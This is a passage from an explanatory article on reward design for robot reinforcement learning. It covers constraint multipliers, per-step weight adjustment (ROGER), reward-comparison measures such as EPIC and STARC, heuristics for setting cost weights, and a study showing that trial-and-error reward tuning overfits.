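The designer set the power limit, and training found the exchange rate of 0.5 m/s per kilowatt. This rate shows how much speed a higher limit would add. Raising the limit by 0.1 kW, to 1.1 kW, would let the robot walk 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m/s faster, at 1.05 m/s.

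The table also shows that the robot used four times the permitted power in the first round, because the multiplier had not yet risen. This weakness does no harm in a simulator, but it might damage a physical robot before the multiplier rises.

Since a multiplier is a weight, this method can miss balanced behaviours, as weighted sums do. If the delivery robot has to maximise speed with an average gentleness of at least 4, the algorithm compares 10 − 4λ for the fast behaviour, 4 for the balanced one and 6λ for the gentle one. The fast behaviour scores highest when λ is below 1 and the gentle one when λ is above 1, so the balanced one is never chosen. Choosing the fast behaviour 60% of the time and the gentle one 40% of the time meets the limit, with an average speed of 6 and an average gentleness of 4. A designer who wants every delivery to be gentle has to apply the limit to each run, for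 example by ending the episode, with no further reward, as soon as the robot handles a parcel roughly.

### A robot trained only on constraints

Ishihara and colleagues removed the reward altogether and described the whole task as a set of limits. The training objective then has the same form as a weighted sum of terms, except that the algorithm adjusts the weights. They tried this on the standing-up task at which their five hand-written rewards had failed. The robot, Tachyon 3, has telescopic legs, and it also had to avoid damaging itself. They set five kinds of limit:

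- At the last step, each hip has to be within 0.001 rad of its target angle and each knee within 0.001 m of its target position.
- The robot must not fall down.
- Its body must not touch the floor.
- No hip may turn faster than 2.0 rad/s.
- The body has to finish parallel to the floor, within a tolerance of 0.01.

The pose limits apply only at the last step. The researchers argue that the robot should be free to choose its intermediate poses, whereas an earlier reward for a similar task penalised the pose at every step. The speed limit applies throughout, and the episode ends whenever a hip exceeds it.

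They trained the policy on one simulated robot and started with poses close to upright. With only the limits on final pose and falling, the robot stood up. When they added every other limit except the one on inclination, the robot finished tilted by 3.8° in roll and 4.7° in pitch. Adding the inclination limit reduced both angles to 0.06°. The full set kept the fastest joint at about 1.7 rad/s, but the body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, above the limit of zero. The final policy worked on the real robot from all 19 starting poses they tried, without further training.

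During training, the multiplier for falling settled early because the robot soon learned not to fall. The multiplier for inclination rose and later dropped, which gave more influence to the limits the robot found harder to meet. A designer using fixed weights would have had to find one compromise for all of training.

The result depended on the learning algorithm. Ishihara and colleagues used a version of SAC that estimates the whole range of possible returns, because the critic's targets shift as the multipliers change. Ordinary SAC with multipliers reached a similar result more slowly, while PPO with multipliers failed to learn the task. This is one task on one robot, so it does not show that constraints generally work better than rewards. The researchers say that their method may not suit goals with no natural limit, such as walking as fast as possible, and suggest combining constraints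 with a reward for such goals.

### Adjusting weights at every step

Ordinary multipliers can take many updates to rise from near zero to a useful value, and this delay matters most when a robot learns in the real world. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) addresses the delay with ROGER, a method that recalculates the weights at every time step based on how close the robot is to each limit.

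For each penalty, ROGER divides an estimate of the penalty by its limit and squares the ratio. It adds these squares and caps the sum at 1 to get Δ. It then gives the main reward a weight of 1 − Δ and divides the remaining Δ among the penalties in proportion to their squared ratios.

In the main experiment, the main reward was forward speed, and the limits on sideways tilt (roll) and forward tilt (pitch) were 0.2 rad each. Suppose the estimates are 0.1 rad for roll and 0.05 rad for pitch. Dividing each estimate by its limit and squaring the result gives 0.25 and 0.0625, so Δ is about 0.31. Speed then gets a weight of 0.69, roll 0.25 and pitch 0.06. If the estimated roll reaches 0.2 rad, Δ is 1 and speed gets no weight until the robot steadies itself. The estimates include a margin of three standard deviations for the randomness of exploration, so the weights change before the average tilt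 reaches the limit.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated 60 kg Unitree B1 quadruped, with 500 training episodes and at least ten repetitions for each method:

| Method | Final speed | Breaches of the tilt limits during training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | About 0.6 m/s | Frequent, with tilts over 30° |
| Fixed penalties, chosen by a search over settings | About 0.3 m/s | 3 in 25,000 steps |
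| CRPO, which switches to reducing penalties after a breach | About 0.3 m/s | None in 25,000 steps |
| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | 1 in 50,000 steps |

ROGER and the two other safe methods almost always kept within the limits, but ROGER was faster. The paper's summary gives the gain as up to 50%, but the speeds reported in the paper show that ROGER was about twice as fast. A standard multiplier method was less safe, with tilts of about 20°.

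The team then trained a physical B1 from scratch in just under an hour per trial. It reached 0.3 m/s after about 40 minutes, kept its roll and pitch within the limits and did not fall in any of five trials. A 15 kg frame with slack ropes was in place to catch it. Five trials without a fall don't rule out a high fall rate, since a method that led to a fall in 30% of trials would still have about a one in six chance of producing that result. The task was also easier because the controller produced a steady rhythm and some of the hip joints were fixed.

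A simulated one-legged hopper was a harder test. It needs torque to move at all, so even its best behaviour is penalised, and small changes in its motion can make it fall. With ROGER, the hopper travelled 20% farther than with the default reward and used 57% less torque, but the method could not guarantee that it would stay upright. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong say that the method's near-perfect record depends on a robot that reacts gently to changes and on training that changes the policy gradually. They also limit the method to quantities the robot measures about its own body, so it cannot yet restrict where the robot goes.

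### Are limits any easier to choose than weights?

Somebody still has to choose the limits that constraints impose, such as 2.0 rad/s or 0.2 rad, and those limits may contradict one another. Tachyon 3's hips have a range of 45°, or 0.79 rad, so at 2.0 rad/s a hip needs at least 0.39 seconds to cross it. If the designer also required the robot to stand up within 0.3 seconds, the robot could not meet both limits from some poses. The multipliers on both constraints would then keep rising, and the behaviour would depend on which rose faster, so the two requirements would again be traded off at a rate nobody chose.

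A limit has physical units. An engineer can look up how fast a joint may safely turn, measure how far a robot can lean before it tips over, and discuss both numbers with someone who knows nothing about the reward function. A torque weight of −0.0002 has no such meaning outside its formula. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong add that intuitive units make engineers less likely to set an unrealistic limit, such as 1° of body tilt. Contradictory limits can also be detected during training, because if a limit's multiplier never stops rising, the policy probably cannot meet that limit. A weighted sum gives no such sign, since some policy always has the highest score.

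The reply is convincing for hardware limits but weaker for matters of taste. No data sheet specifies how smooth a walk should be, and a limit on smoothness is no easier to justify than a weight. A constraint also doesn't reward the robot for doing better than the limit. Under the rule for Tachyon 3, turning a hip at 1.9 rad/s is as good as turning it at 0.5 rad/s, even if the slower movement would wear the joint less. And a limit of one crash in 100,000 trips is hard to enforce, because the algorithm has to measure a rate that low before it can adjust the multiplier. The most defensible design probably uses constraints for hardware and safety limits, and a reward for quantities the designer always wants more of.

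### Comparing two reward functions

After changing a weight or a limit, a designer may want to know how much the new reward function differs from the old one. Comparing returns doesn't measure this, because if one policy earns 900 under one reward function and another earns 12 under a second, the second designer may only have divided every reward by 100 or left out a bonus for standing. Comparing rewards step by step can also mislead. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward function and a large multiple of it can be far apart numerically but rank all policies identically. Two reward functions with tiny values of opposite sign can be almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders.

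The usual alternative is to train a policy on each reward function and watch what it does. This takes time, and if a policy fails, the designer cannot tell whether the reward or the learning algorithm was at fault. A policy can also succeed even though its reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. Both rankings lead the robot to A, so the mistake shows only when A is unreachable and the robot goes to C, the user's last choice.

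#### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a measure that compares two reward functions without training a policy. It removes differences in potential-based shaping and scale, the two kinds of difference that leave the best policy unchanged in tasks that never end.

The first step puts each reward function into a standard form. For a move from state s to state s′, the standard form is

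reward for the move + γ × (average reward for moves from s′) − (average reward for moves from s) − γ × (average reward for all moves)

The averages are over a chosen distribution of states and actions. Suppose a designer adds shaping with a high potential at s′. The shaping raises the reward for arriving at s′ and lowers the reward for every move away from it by a matching amount, so the second term cancels the increase. The third term cancels the effect of the potential at s, and the last term removes what remains of the shaping.

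The second step calculates ρ, the correlation between the two standard forms over a sample of moves. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying one reward function by 100 has no effect. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

In an example world with two places, far and near, the original reward is 1 for any move that ends at the near place. A second designer adds shaping with a potential of 2 at the near place, then multiplies the whole reward by 10. All four moves are equally common, and γ is 1.

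| Move | Original reward | Shaped and multiplied | Original, standard form | Shaped, standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far to far | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Far to near | 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Near to far | 0 | −20 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Near to near | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

The raw rewards have a correlation of 0.83, which would give a distance of 0.29. After the first step, one column is exactly ten times the other, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0.

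In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.27 between two reward functions, even though both lead to the same best route when every move succeeds. One of them gives a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff. If the ground is slippery, only that reward function makes a detour worthwhile, so a designer who tested only on dry ground would have missed the difference.

They also compared four learned reward functions with the true reward in a simulated maze. Two had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 and produced policies with returns of about −5.5, almost as good as the −5.2 from training on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78 and produced policies with returns of −27 and −31.

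#### What EPIC can miss

The distance between two reward functions depends on which moves are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage that matches the true reward almost everywhere but gives a higher reward at one remote spot than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 when the moves came from a robot acting at random, but 0.40 when they came from a mixture of random and expert moves, which reached that spot more often. A policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as one trained on the worst of the learned rewards.

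A driving reward with a crash penalty of 50 can appear identical to one with a penalty of 10 million if the sample contains no crashes. To compare them, a designer has to include crashes in the sample on purpose.

EPIC also ignores any constant added to every reward, because it assumes a task that goes on forever with a discount factor γ below 1. If a fall ends the episode, such a constant can determine whether falling earns the robot more total reward than staying upright. Unless the designer treats the time after a fall as part of the task, two reward functions with an EPIC distance of 0 could still lead to different behaviour.

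*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also criticises EPIC, because its averages include physically impossible moves, such as jumping from one side of a room to the other. The training data for a learned reward function contains no such moves, so the function may give them arbitrary values. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses an approximate model of the world to keep the comparison close to realistic moves.

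Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, proposed a family of measures called STARC that also account for which moves are possible. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds and checked how well each measure predicted the loss from training on the wrong one. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a version of STARC. They say STARC takes little computation, but *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) disputes this, because the leading versions need an estimate of a policy's long-run value, which can take nearly as much computation as the training these measures are meant to avoid. For a robot arm in a continuous simulation, STARC estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward function and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is 0. It still ranked four alternatives in the expected order.

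None of these measures can find the right weights. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) note that EPIC can check a learned reward only against the true reward, which is usually unavailable when people learn rewards. Without it, EPIC can group similar reward functions but cannot identify the correct group. Their own method searches for the simplest equivalent of a reward function, so that a person can read it. In a grid world, it turned heavily shaped rewards back into something close to a single reward at the goal. Learned rewards stayed noisy and hard to read, which suggests that they contained real errors as well as shaping.

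## Which rules of thumb do practitioners use to set costs?

Designers who tune weights by hand use rules of thumb to choose the starting values. Each rule depends on an assumption about the robot or the task, and it fails when that assumption is wrong.

### Bryson's rule

Control engineers often set the weights of a quadratic cost with Bryson's rule, which gives each squared quantity the weight

weight = 1/(largest acceptable value)²

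Suppose a robot arm may miss its target by up to 0.1 m and may use up to 20 N m of torque at a joint. The weight on squared position error is then 1/0.1² = 100, and the weight on squared torque is 1/20² = 0.0025. An error of 0.1 m adds 100 × 0.1² = 1 to the cost, and a torque of 20 N m adds 0.0025 × 20² = 1. The units cancel, so the designer can add the two terms. The best policy will still exceed 20 N m if that reduces position error enough, because the limits aren't constraints.

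The torque penalty for Sabatini and colleagues' Unitree quadrupeds is consistent with the rule. If twelve joints at 20 N m each should give a total penalty of 1, the weight is 1/(12 × 20²), or about 0.0002, which is the published value. By the same calculation, the ANYmal weight of 0.00001 corresponds to about 91 N m per joint. These calculations don't show that anyone used the rule to choose those weights.

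Bryson's rule treats reaching the limit as equally bad for every quantity. If a position error of 0.1 m ruins the part while a torque of 20 N m only warms the motor, the designer still has to raise the position weight by judgement. Squaring the quantities can also penalize harmless values too heavily, since half the largest acceptable torque still receives a quarter of the full penalty.

To train a Unitree G1 humanoid to run and hop, Ghansah, An and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, divided each leg torque by that joint's maximum and raised the result to the sixth power instead of squaring it, so that the penalty falls mainly on torques close to the maximum. For a single joint, half the maximum torque gives a penalty of 0.016 instead of 0.25, and 90% of the maximum gives 0.53 instead of 0.81.

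### The width of a tracking kernel

In a tracking kernel, the width plays the same role as the largest acceptable value in Bryson's rule. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026) train a G1 to copy human movement. Their kernels for position, rotation, velocity and angular velocity all have a weight of 1.0, but their widths are 0.3 m, 0.4 rad, 1.0 m/s and 3.14 rad/s. Errors of these sizes all reduce the reward by the same amount, so the widths determine how large an error in one unit must be to count as much as an error in another.

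The width σ also determines how large an error e can be before the robot stops getting a useful signal. The table gives the share of the maximum reward for three widths, using the kernel exp(−e²/σ²).

| Velocity error | Width 0.25 m/s | Width 0.5 m/s | Width 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.00 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |

With a kernel width of 0.5 m/s, a robot that reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s gains 0.16 in reward. Reducing its error from 1.5 to 1.4 m/s gains only 0.0003, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Widening the kernel to 1.5 m/s restores a useful signal at large errors but barely rewards precision. Removing the last 0.1 m/s of error then adds less than half a percent to the reward, which a small effort penalty could cancel.

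A sensible first width is therefore close to the robot's error early in training. If the task also needs precision, the designer can narrow the kernel later or add a second one. Suppose an arm starts 0.5 m from its target and must place a part within 1 cm. A kernel with a width of 0.03 m gives no usable signal at the start, but one with a width of 0.3 m rises from 0.06 to 0.17 as the arm covers the first 10 cm. Over the last centimetre, the wide kernel rises by only 0.001 and the narrow one by 0.1. Adding the two kernels gives a usable signal at both distances.

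The designer can also combine a kernel with a penalty that does not flatten out at large errors. Ghansah and colleagues use velocity kernels and a penalty of 0.5 times the squared error in the body's motion. Reducing a velocity error from 1.5 to 1.4 m/s lowers that penalty by 0.145, even if the kernel barely changes.

Published widths are hard to interpret without their formulas, which differ between papers. Ghansah and colleagues halve the squared error inside the exponential. In *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025) train robots to mimic people and dogs, and use exp(−|e|/σ), which doesn't square the error. For a σ of 0.5 and an error of 1.5, the formula in the table gives 0.0001, Ghansah's gives 0.01 and Heyrman's gives 0.05.

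### Multiplying terms

Adding kernels lets a robot make up for failure on one with success on another. Multiplying them prevents this. Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, did so for a Unitree Go2 quadruped with an arm on its back, which they trained to keep working after a leg motor fails. The reward for the position and orientation of the robot's hand is

exp(−a − b) = exp(−a) × exp(−b)

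where a is the weighted position error and b the weighted orientation error. Suppose the hand points the right way but is far from the target, so that the orientation kernel is 1 and the position kernel is 0.02. If the designer added the kernels with weights of 0.5, the robot would receive 0.51, about half the maximum. Under multiplication it receives 0.02.

Multiplying reward terms can favour balanced behaviour that no weighted sum would select. A delivery robot that scored 4 for speed and 4 for gentleness would get 16, while one that scored 0 on either would get 0. But this works only for quantities the robot can measure in the same step, such as the position and orientation of a hand.

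The disadvantage of multiplication is that one low factor reduces the reward for improving any of the others. If two factors are both 0.1 and the robot doubles one of them, an equally weighted sum rises by 0.05 but the product rises by only 0.01. Adding more factors also shrinks the reward, since ten factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.35. Multiplication works best for a few requirements that are all essential and that the robot can already partly meet.

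A designer can also multiply the whole task reward by exp(−penalties). The reward then never falls below zero, so the robot cannot gain by ending an episode early. But if the penalties are large at the start of training, the robot receives almost no reward for progress on the task.

### Task first, penalties later

Designers often get the task working before they add penalties for effort and jerky movement. An untrained robot can reduce its penalties immediately by moving less, but it has to learn a skill before it can earn the task reward. Suppose one of the Unitree quadrupeds thrashes with 25 N m at each of its 12 joints. With a penalty weight of 0.0002, its torque penalty is 12 × 25² × 0.0002 = 1.5 per second, as much as perfect velocity tracking would earn.

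Zhong and colleagues applied the same order to parts of the body. They held the arm still for the first 10,000 of 80,000 training iterations while the legs learned to walk. When they released the arm, they added the hand reward and penalties on the arm's power use and on abrupt changes in planned posture. They also changed the existing weights:

| Term | Legs only | Legs and arm |
|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded velocity | 1.0 | 0.7 |
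| Following the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Error in body posture | −5 | −10 |
| Position and orientation of the hand | none | 1.0 |

The two tracking weights were lowered because the robot now had to balance walking against reaching and adjusting its posture. Adding the hand reward to the finished walking reward changed how much accurate walking was worth.

Software can also introduce penalties gradually, as in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*. A simple schedule is

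weight at iteration t = final weight × min(1, t/T)

where T is the iteration at which the penalty reaches full strength. A tenth of the way through, the thrashing quadruped would lose 0.15 per second instead of 1.5. The robot has time to discover walking, and the later penalties then refine it.

Raising penalties during training makes total reward harder to interpret, because it can fall while the robot improves. A designer has to watch the unweighted terms instead. Low initial penalties can also lead to bad gaits. For example, a robot with no penalty on joint acceleration may learn to move by vibrating, and a penalty added later has to make it abandon a gait that already earns reward. If the penalties rise too fast, the robot may also learn to stand still instead of walking.

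### Survival bonuses

As penalties grow, the reward for an average step can become negative. The robot can then score higher by falling early, because this ends the episode and stops the penalties (see the discussion of constant offsets). A survival bonus, which is a fixed reward for every step before a failure, can help offset this. Zeng and colleagues give it a weight of 1.0, alongside tracking terms that add up to at most 4.5.

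Too large a bonus for staying upright discourages the robot from attempting the task. Suppose a robot earns 1 more per second by walking than by standing, but its early attempts at walking end in a fall after 5 seconds of a 20-second episode. With a bonus of 0.2 per second, it earns 5 × 1.2 = 6 by walking and 20 × 0.2 = 4 by standing. With a bonus of 1, it earns 10 by walking and 20 by standing. Standing earns more whenever the bonus exceeds one third. Walking without falling would still earn the most under either bonus, but a robot that learns to stand still may never practise walking enough to stop falling.

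Some designers penalise falls. Heyrman and colleagues give a fall a weight of −1,000 on the four-legged ANYmal D. They trained in Isaac Lab at 50 steps per second. If they kept its default scaling, which multiplies each reward by the length of a time step, a fall subtracts 20 from the total reward. The tracking terms add at most 11.5 per second, so the penalty would equal less than two seconds of perfect tracking. The robot also loses whatever reward it would have received in the rest of the episode.

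A long episode is also weak evidence of success. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) compared two controllers for a quadruped under the same reward. Both had high survival rates, but one survived by standing still. Its velocity error stayed above 1.4, while the other controller's fell below 0.3.

### Imitating a reference motion

Designers add many corrective terms because natural movement is hard to describe. With imitation, they use an example instead. At each moment, the reward depends on how closely the robot's pose and velocity match a recording of a person or animal, adapted to the robot's body.

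Tracking reference motions can shorten the reward considerably. Zhong and colleagues used 17 terms to teach a quadruped to walk, including ones for foot placement, foot height and slipping. Zeng and colleagues used eight for a humanoid with a far wider range of movements. Five are tracking kernels, two penalise abrupt actions and joints at their limits, and one is a survival bonus. The information about how the feet should move comes from a collection of 102 million frames of motion, or about 570 hours, instead of from dedicated reward terms.

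The designer still has to choose which features of the recording to include in the reward. Zeng and colleagues compare positions in a fixed, global frame because walking forward and marching in place can become indistinguishable if the reward ignores how the body travels through space. Heyrman and colleagues left their humanoids' ankles out of the imitation reward so that these joints could adapt to the ground.

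Recordings can also contain motions that the robot cannot perform. Heyrman and colleagues discarded dog motions with pronounced spine bending because ANYmal D has a rigid body. Filtering left about 10 minutes of motion, which they expanded to 52 minutes with mirrored and rescaled copies. They also report that humanoids need more reward tuning than quadrupeds. Even with imitation, the humanoids still needed style terms, so they added terms for lifting the feet, sliding, stance width and level soles.

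Ghansah and colleagues avoided recordings by training a first policy to generate reference motions. This policy controls a simplified G1 whose mass is all in one rigid body, and was trained with a hand-written reward with 16 terms. A second policy then learns to follow these motions under full physics, using rewards from BeyondMimic, an earlier imitation method. The team added a kernel for the original velocity command, because copying a simplified robot's motion doesn't ensure that the real one moves at the right speed. They also kept the torque penalty. Most of the manual reward design had moved to the first policy.

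### Copying weights from earlier work

A published reward function gives a designer values that have already worked on at least one robot. The table compares four from 2025 and 2026. It shows the legs-only stage from Zhong and colleagues and the simplified model from Ghansah and colleagues.

| Term | Zhong and colleagues, Go2 with arm | Heyrman and colleagues, ANYmal D | Zeng and colleagues, G1 | Ghansah and colleagues, G1 |
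|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Angular velocity tracking | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 8 |
| Change in action, squared | −0.01 | −0.015 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Joint acceleration, squared | −0.00000025 | −0.0000004 | none | −0.0003 |
| Joint torque | −0.0001 | −0.00003 | none | −1.0, on the share of the maximum |
| Collision or unwanted contact | −5 | −1 | none | −2 |
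| Falling or surviving | none | −1,000 for a fall | +1 for surviving | none |

All four reward functions include a velocity-tracking term and a penalty on changes in the action. Three also penalise joint acceleration, torque and unwanted contact. Zeng's can omit the acceleration and torque penalties, probably because a robot that matches a smooth human motion already moves smoothly.

Much of the large difference between the four papers' weights comes from scale. The penalty on changes in the action varies by a factor of 100, but by a factor of only about 17 when divided by each paper's weight on linear velocity. For joint acceleration, the largest weight is 1,200 times the smallest. However, Ghansah and colleagues average that term over the joints instead of summing it, and their velocity weight is 16. If their G1 has 29 joints, like the one Zeng and colleagues used, correcting for both leaves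 a factor of about four. Even this comparison is rough, because the policies define their actions differently and the robots vary in size.

Linear velocity has exactly twice the weight of turning rate in Zhong's legs-only reward, Ghansah's reward, and Sabatini and colleagues' quadruped reward. Khandelwal and Gupta also kept this ratio through every change they made to the tracking weights. Copying is the most likely explanation, as it is for the identical weights on vertical speed noted earlier.

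Copied weights fail when the robot or the rest of the reward function differs. Heyrman and colleagues appear to use a fall penalty of −1,000 on all three robots they trained, but the largest weight on any positive term is 3 for ANYmal D, 10 for the Unitree H1 humanoid and 30 for the Fourier N1 humanoid. The same penalty is therefore much milder on the N1 relative to the rest of the reward.

The signs of printed weights can also cause errors. Zhong and colleagues print weights of +4.0 for excessive foot force and for movement of a foot that should be planted, although the paper describes the second term as a penalty. Someone who copied the printed formulas literally would reward the robot for stamping and slipping, but the paper's code may reverse the sign elsewhere.

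Khandelwal and Gupta copied four reward terms from openly available code. The terms encouraged the robot to move diagonal pairs of legs together, keep each foot in the air for a similar amount of time, move symmetrically, and keep its feet on the ground when there was no command. Some of the initial penalties were so harsh that the policies collapsed. With moderate penalties and more weight on gait and tracking, the copied terms helped produce the project's best results.

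### "Raise the weight on what you want"

If a robot follows its speed command badly, the obvious remedy is to raise the weight on speed tracking. Khandelwal and Gupta offer a useful test of this rule. A person set the general direction, and an AI agent edited the reward function, started training runs and analysed the results. In more than 70 experiments with a simulated 12-joint quadruped, the agent varied several weights, often one at a time.

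The project's best run had tracking weights of 7 for linear velocity and 3.5 for turning. Raising them to 8 and 4 gave a higher total reward but less accurate walking:

| Tracking weights | Total reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3.5 | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| 8 and 4 | 174.1 | 0.282 |

The change in weights accounts for the higher total. If the entire reward came from tracking and the robot's behaviour stayed the same, the total would rise from 153.4 to 153.4 × 8/7 = 175.3, slightly more than the reported total. Khandelwal and Gupta recommend dividing each tracking term by its weight before comparing runs, or using the velocity error, which doesn't depend on the weights.

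Raising one weight reduces the relative influence of every other term, including terms that may help with the task. In this project, the robot tracked speed more accurately when penalties on body height and tilt were stronger. Khandelwal and Gupta suggest that the penalties kept the robot in a stance from which it could follow commands well. Raising the weight on posture may therefore improve tracking.

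The evidence on smaller tracking weights is less clear. The paper lists an error of 0.27 for a run with weights of 7 and 3.5, but elsewhere it gives about 0.32 for those weights and says that 5 and 2.5 did better, at about 0.29. The results support a warning against weights of 8 and 4 in this setting, but they don't show whether 7 and 3.5 were better than 5 and 2.5.

The reward for a diagonal gait also worked best at an intermediate weight. The agent tried weights from 0 to 2.5, and Khandelwal and Gupta report that 0.5 was best. They think a weaker gait reward gave the algorithm more freedom to reduce the tracking error. The evidence against a lower weight is fairly direct, since the error was 0.272 at 0.25 and 0.263 at 0.5. There is weaker evidence against a higher weight, because in two otherwise similar runs the error was 0.27 at 1.0 and 0.271 at 0.5.

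An early run that collapsed and the best run of the project both used height and tilt penalties of −10. The early run also had a penalty of −0.1 on contact forces, apparently ten times the later value. In the best run, the contact penalty subtracted about 0.4 from the reward and the tracking terms added about 8.7. At ten times the weight, the same contacts would have subtracted 4, nearly half of the tracking reward. Other terms also differed between the runs, so this doesn't prove that the contact penalty caused the collapse, but it does show that whether −10 is too harsh depends on the other terms.

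All these differences in error are small, and the study doesn't show how much they would vary by chance. Repeats of the best configuration on different processors gave the same total reward and velocity error to every reported digit, which suggests that the runs used the same random seed. If so, they confirm that the software is repeatable but don't test whether the weights would rank the same with a different seed.

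## What goes wrong when rewards are tuned by trial and error?

A reward tuned by trial and error may suit only the algorithm and settings the designer used, or it may encourage behaviour nobody wanted. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, looked for both faults. They first polled 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error for their latest reward function. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had also done so.

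### Overfitting a reward function

A statistical model overfits when it matches its training data closely but predicts new data badly. Booth and colleagues extend the idea to reward functions, calling one overfit if it performs better than some alternative under the conditions the designer tuned it for, but worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments. They compare the two reward functions by the task metric, because returns under different reward functions are not comparable.

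Their test environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, an agent (a simulated learner) can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each state the agent can be in: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, in that order.

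The researchers chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1. After they discarded combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, 5,196 reward functions remained. They trained agents on each one with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. They averaged the results over ten runs of 2,000 episodes. The score counted non-hungry steps throughout training, so faster learning also raised it. They then changed one setting, repeated the training and compared the two rankings of reward functions.

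Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Setting changed | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
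| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 | 55.5% |

A reward function that worked better than another under one setting was only slightly more likely than not to work better under a different setting. The reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is an extreme case. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained with it spent about 47 of every 200 steps not hungry when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 6 when it was 0.99.

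Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers tested 107 expert-written reward functions with Q-learning, PPO and two other neural-network methods, A2C and DDQN. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for PPO and A2C. With the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], DDQN scored 232,055 non-hungry steps over 5,000 episodes and A2C scored 107. The researchers had picked this example because it had the largest gap, so the gap was partly luck. In thirty repeats, DDQN averaged about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000, which is still more than half the original gap.

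Random variation between training runs also lowers the correlations, so the settings may not explain all of the disagreement. Many of the 5,196 functions are ones no sensible designer would consider, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 plans only about two steps ahead. The 107 expert functions are a more realistic sample, and their rankings barely agreed either.

A team that tunes its reward and trains its final robot with the same algorithm and settings may lose little from overfitting the reward to them. Overfitting is a bigger problem when the team compares algorithms. If it tunes a reward for PPO and then runs SAC on the same reward, PPO has an unfair advantage. Booth and colleagues give the example of removing one component of an algorithm to test whether it helps. Performance may drop only because the designer tuned the reward with that component in place. Knox and colleagues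 suspect that designers also train for longer once they have settled on a reward, so they may have tuned it for runs that were too short. Another team that copies the reward weights will probably change several of these conditions at once.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Most were graduate students, from four American research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and the ten with the best agents would get a $10 bonus. The first 12 struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 had a 4 × 4 grid.

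Any of the available algorithms could learn from the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1]. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped their reward. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average.

The food and water moved to different corners each time a participant trained a new agent, so the reward had to work for every layout. The researchers computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the task metric as the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submissions passed. Only 47% also passed when the food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. This check doesn't depend on how well an algorithm learns, because it tests the behaviour that the reward makes optimal.

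The researchers also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22, an earlier attempt beat the final choice by at least 20,000 non-hungry steps with one or more algorithms. One participant had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

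The figure of 15 is less reliable than the 53%. A gap of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is only four steps out of 200 per episode. Each participant's final choice was compared with several earlier attempts under three algorithms, so some earlier attempts would probably have beaten it by chance. The test also didn't use the algorithm settings that participants had chosen to go with their rewards.

### Why one agent kept drinking

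One participant submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0].

| State | Task metric | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
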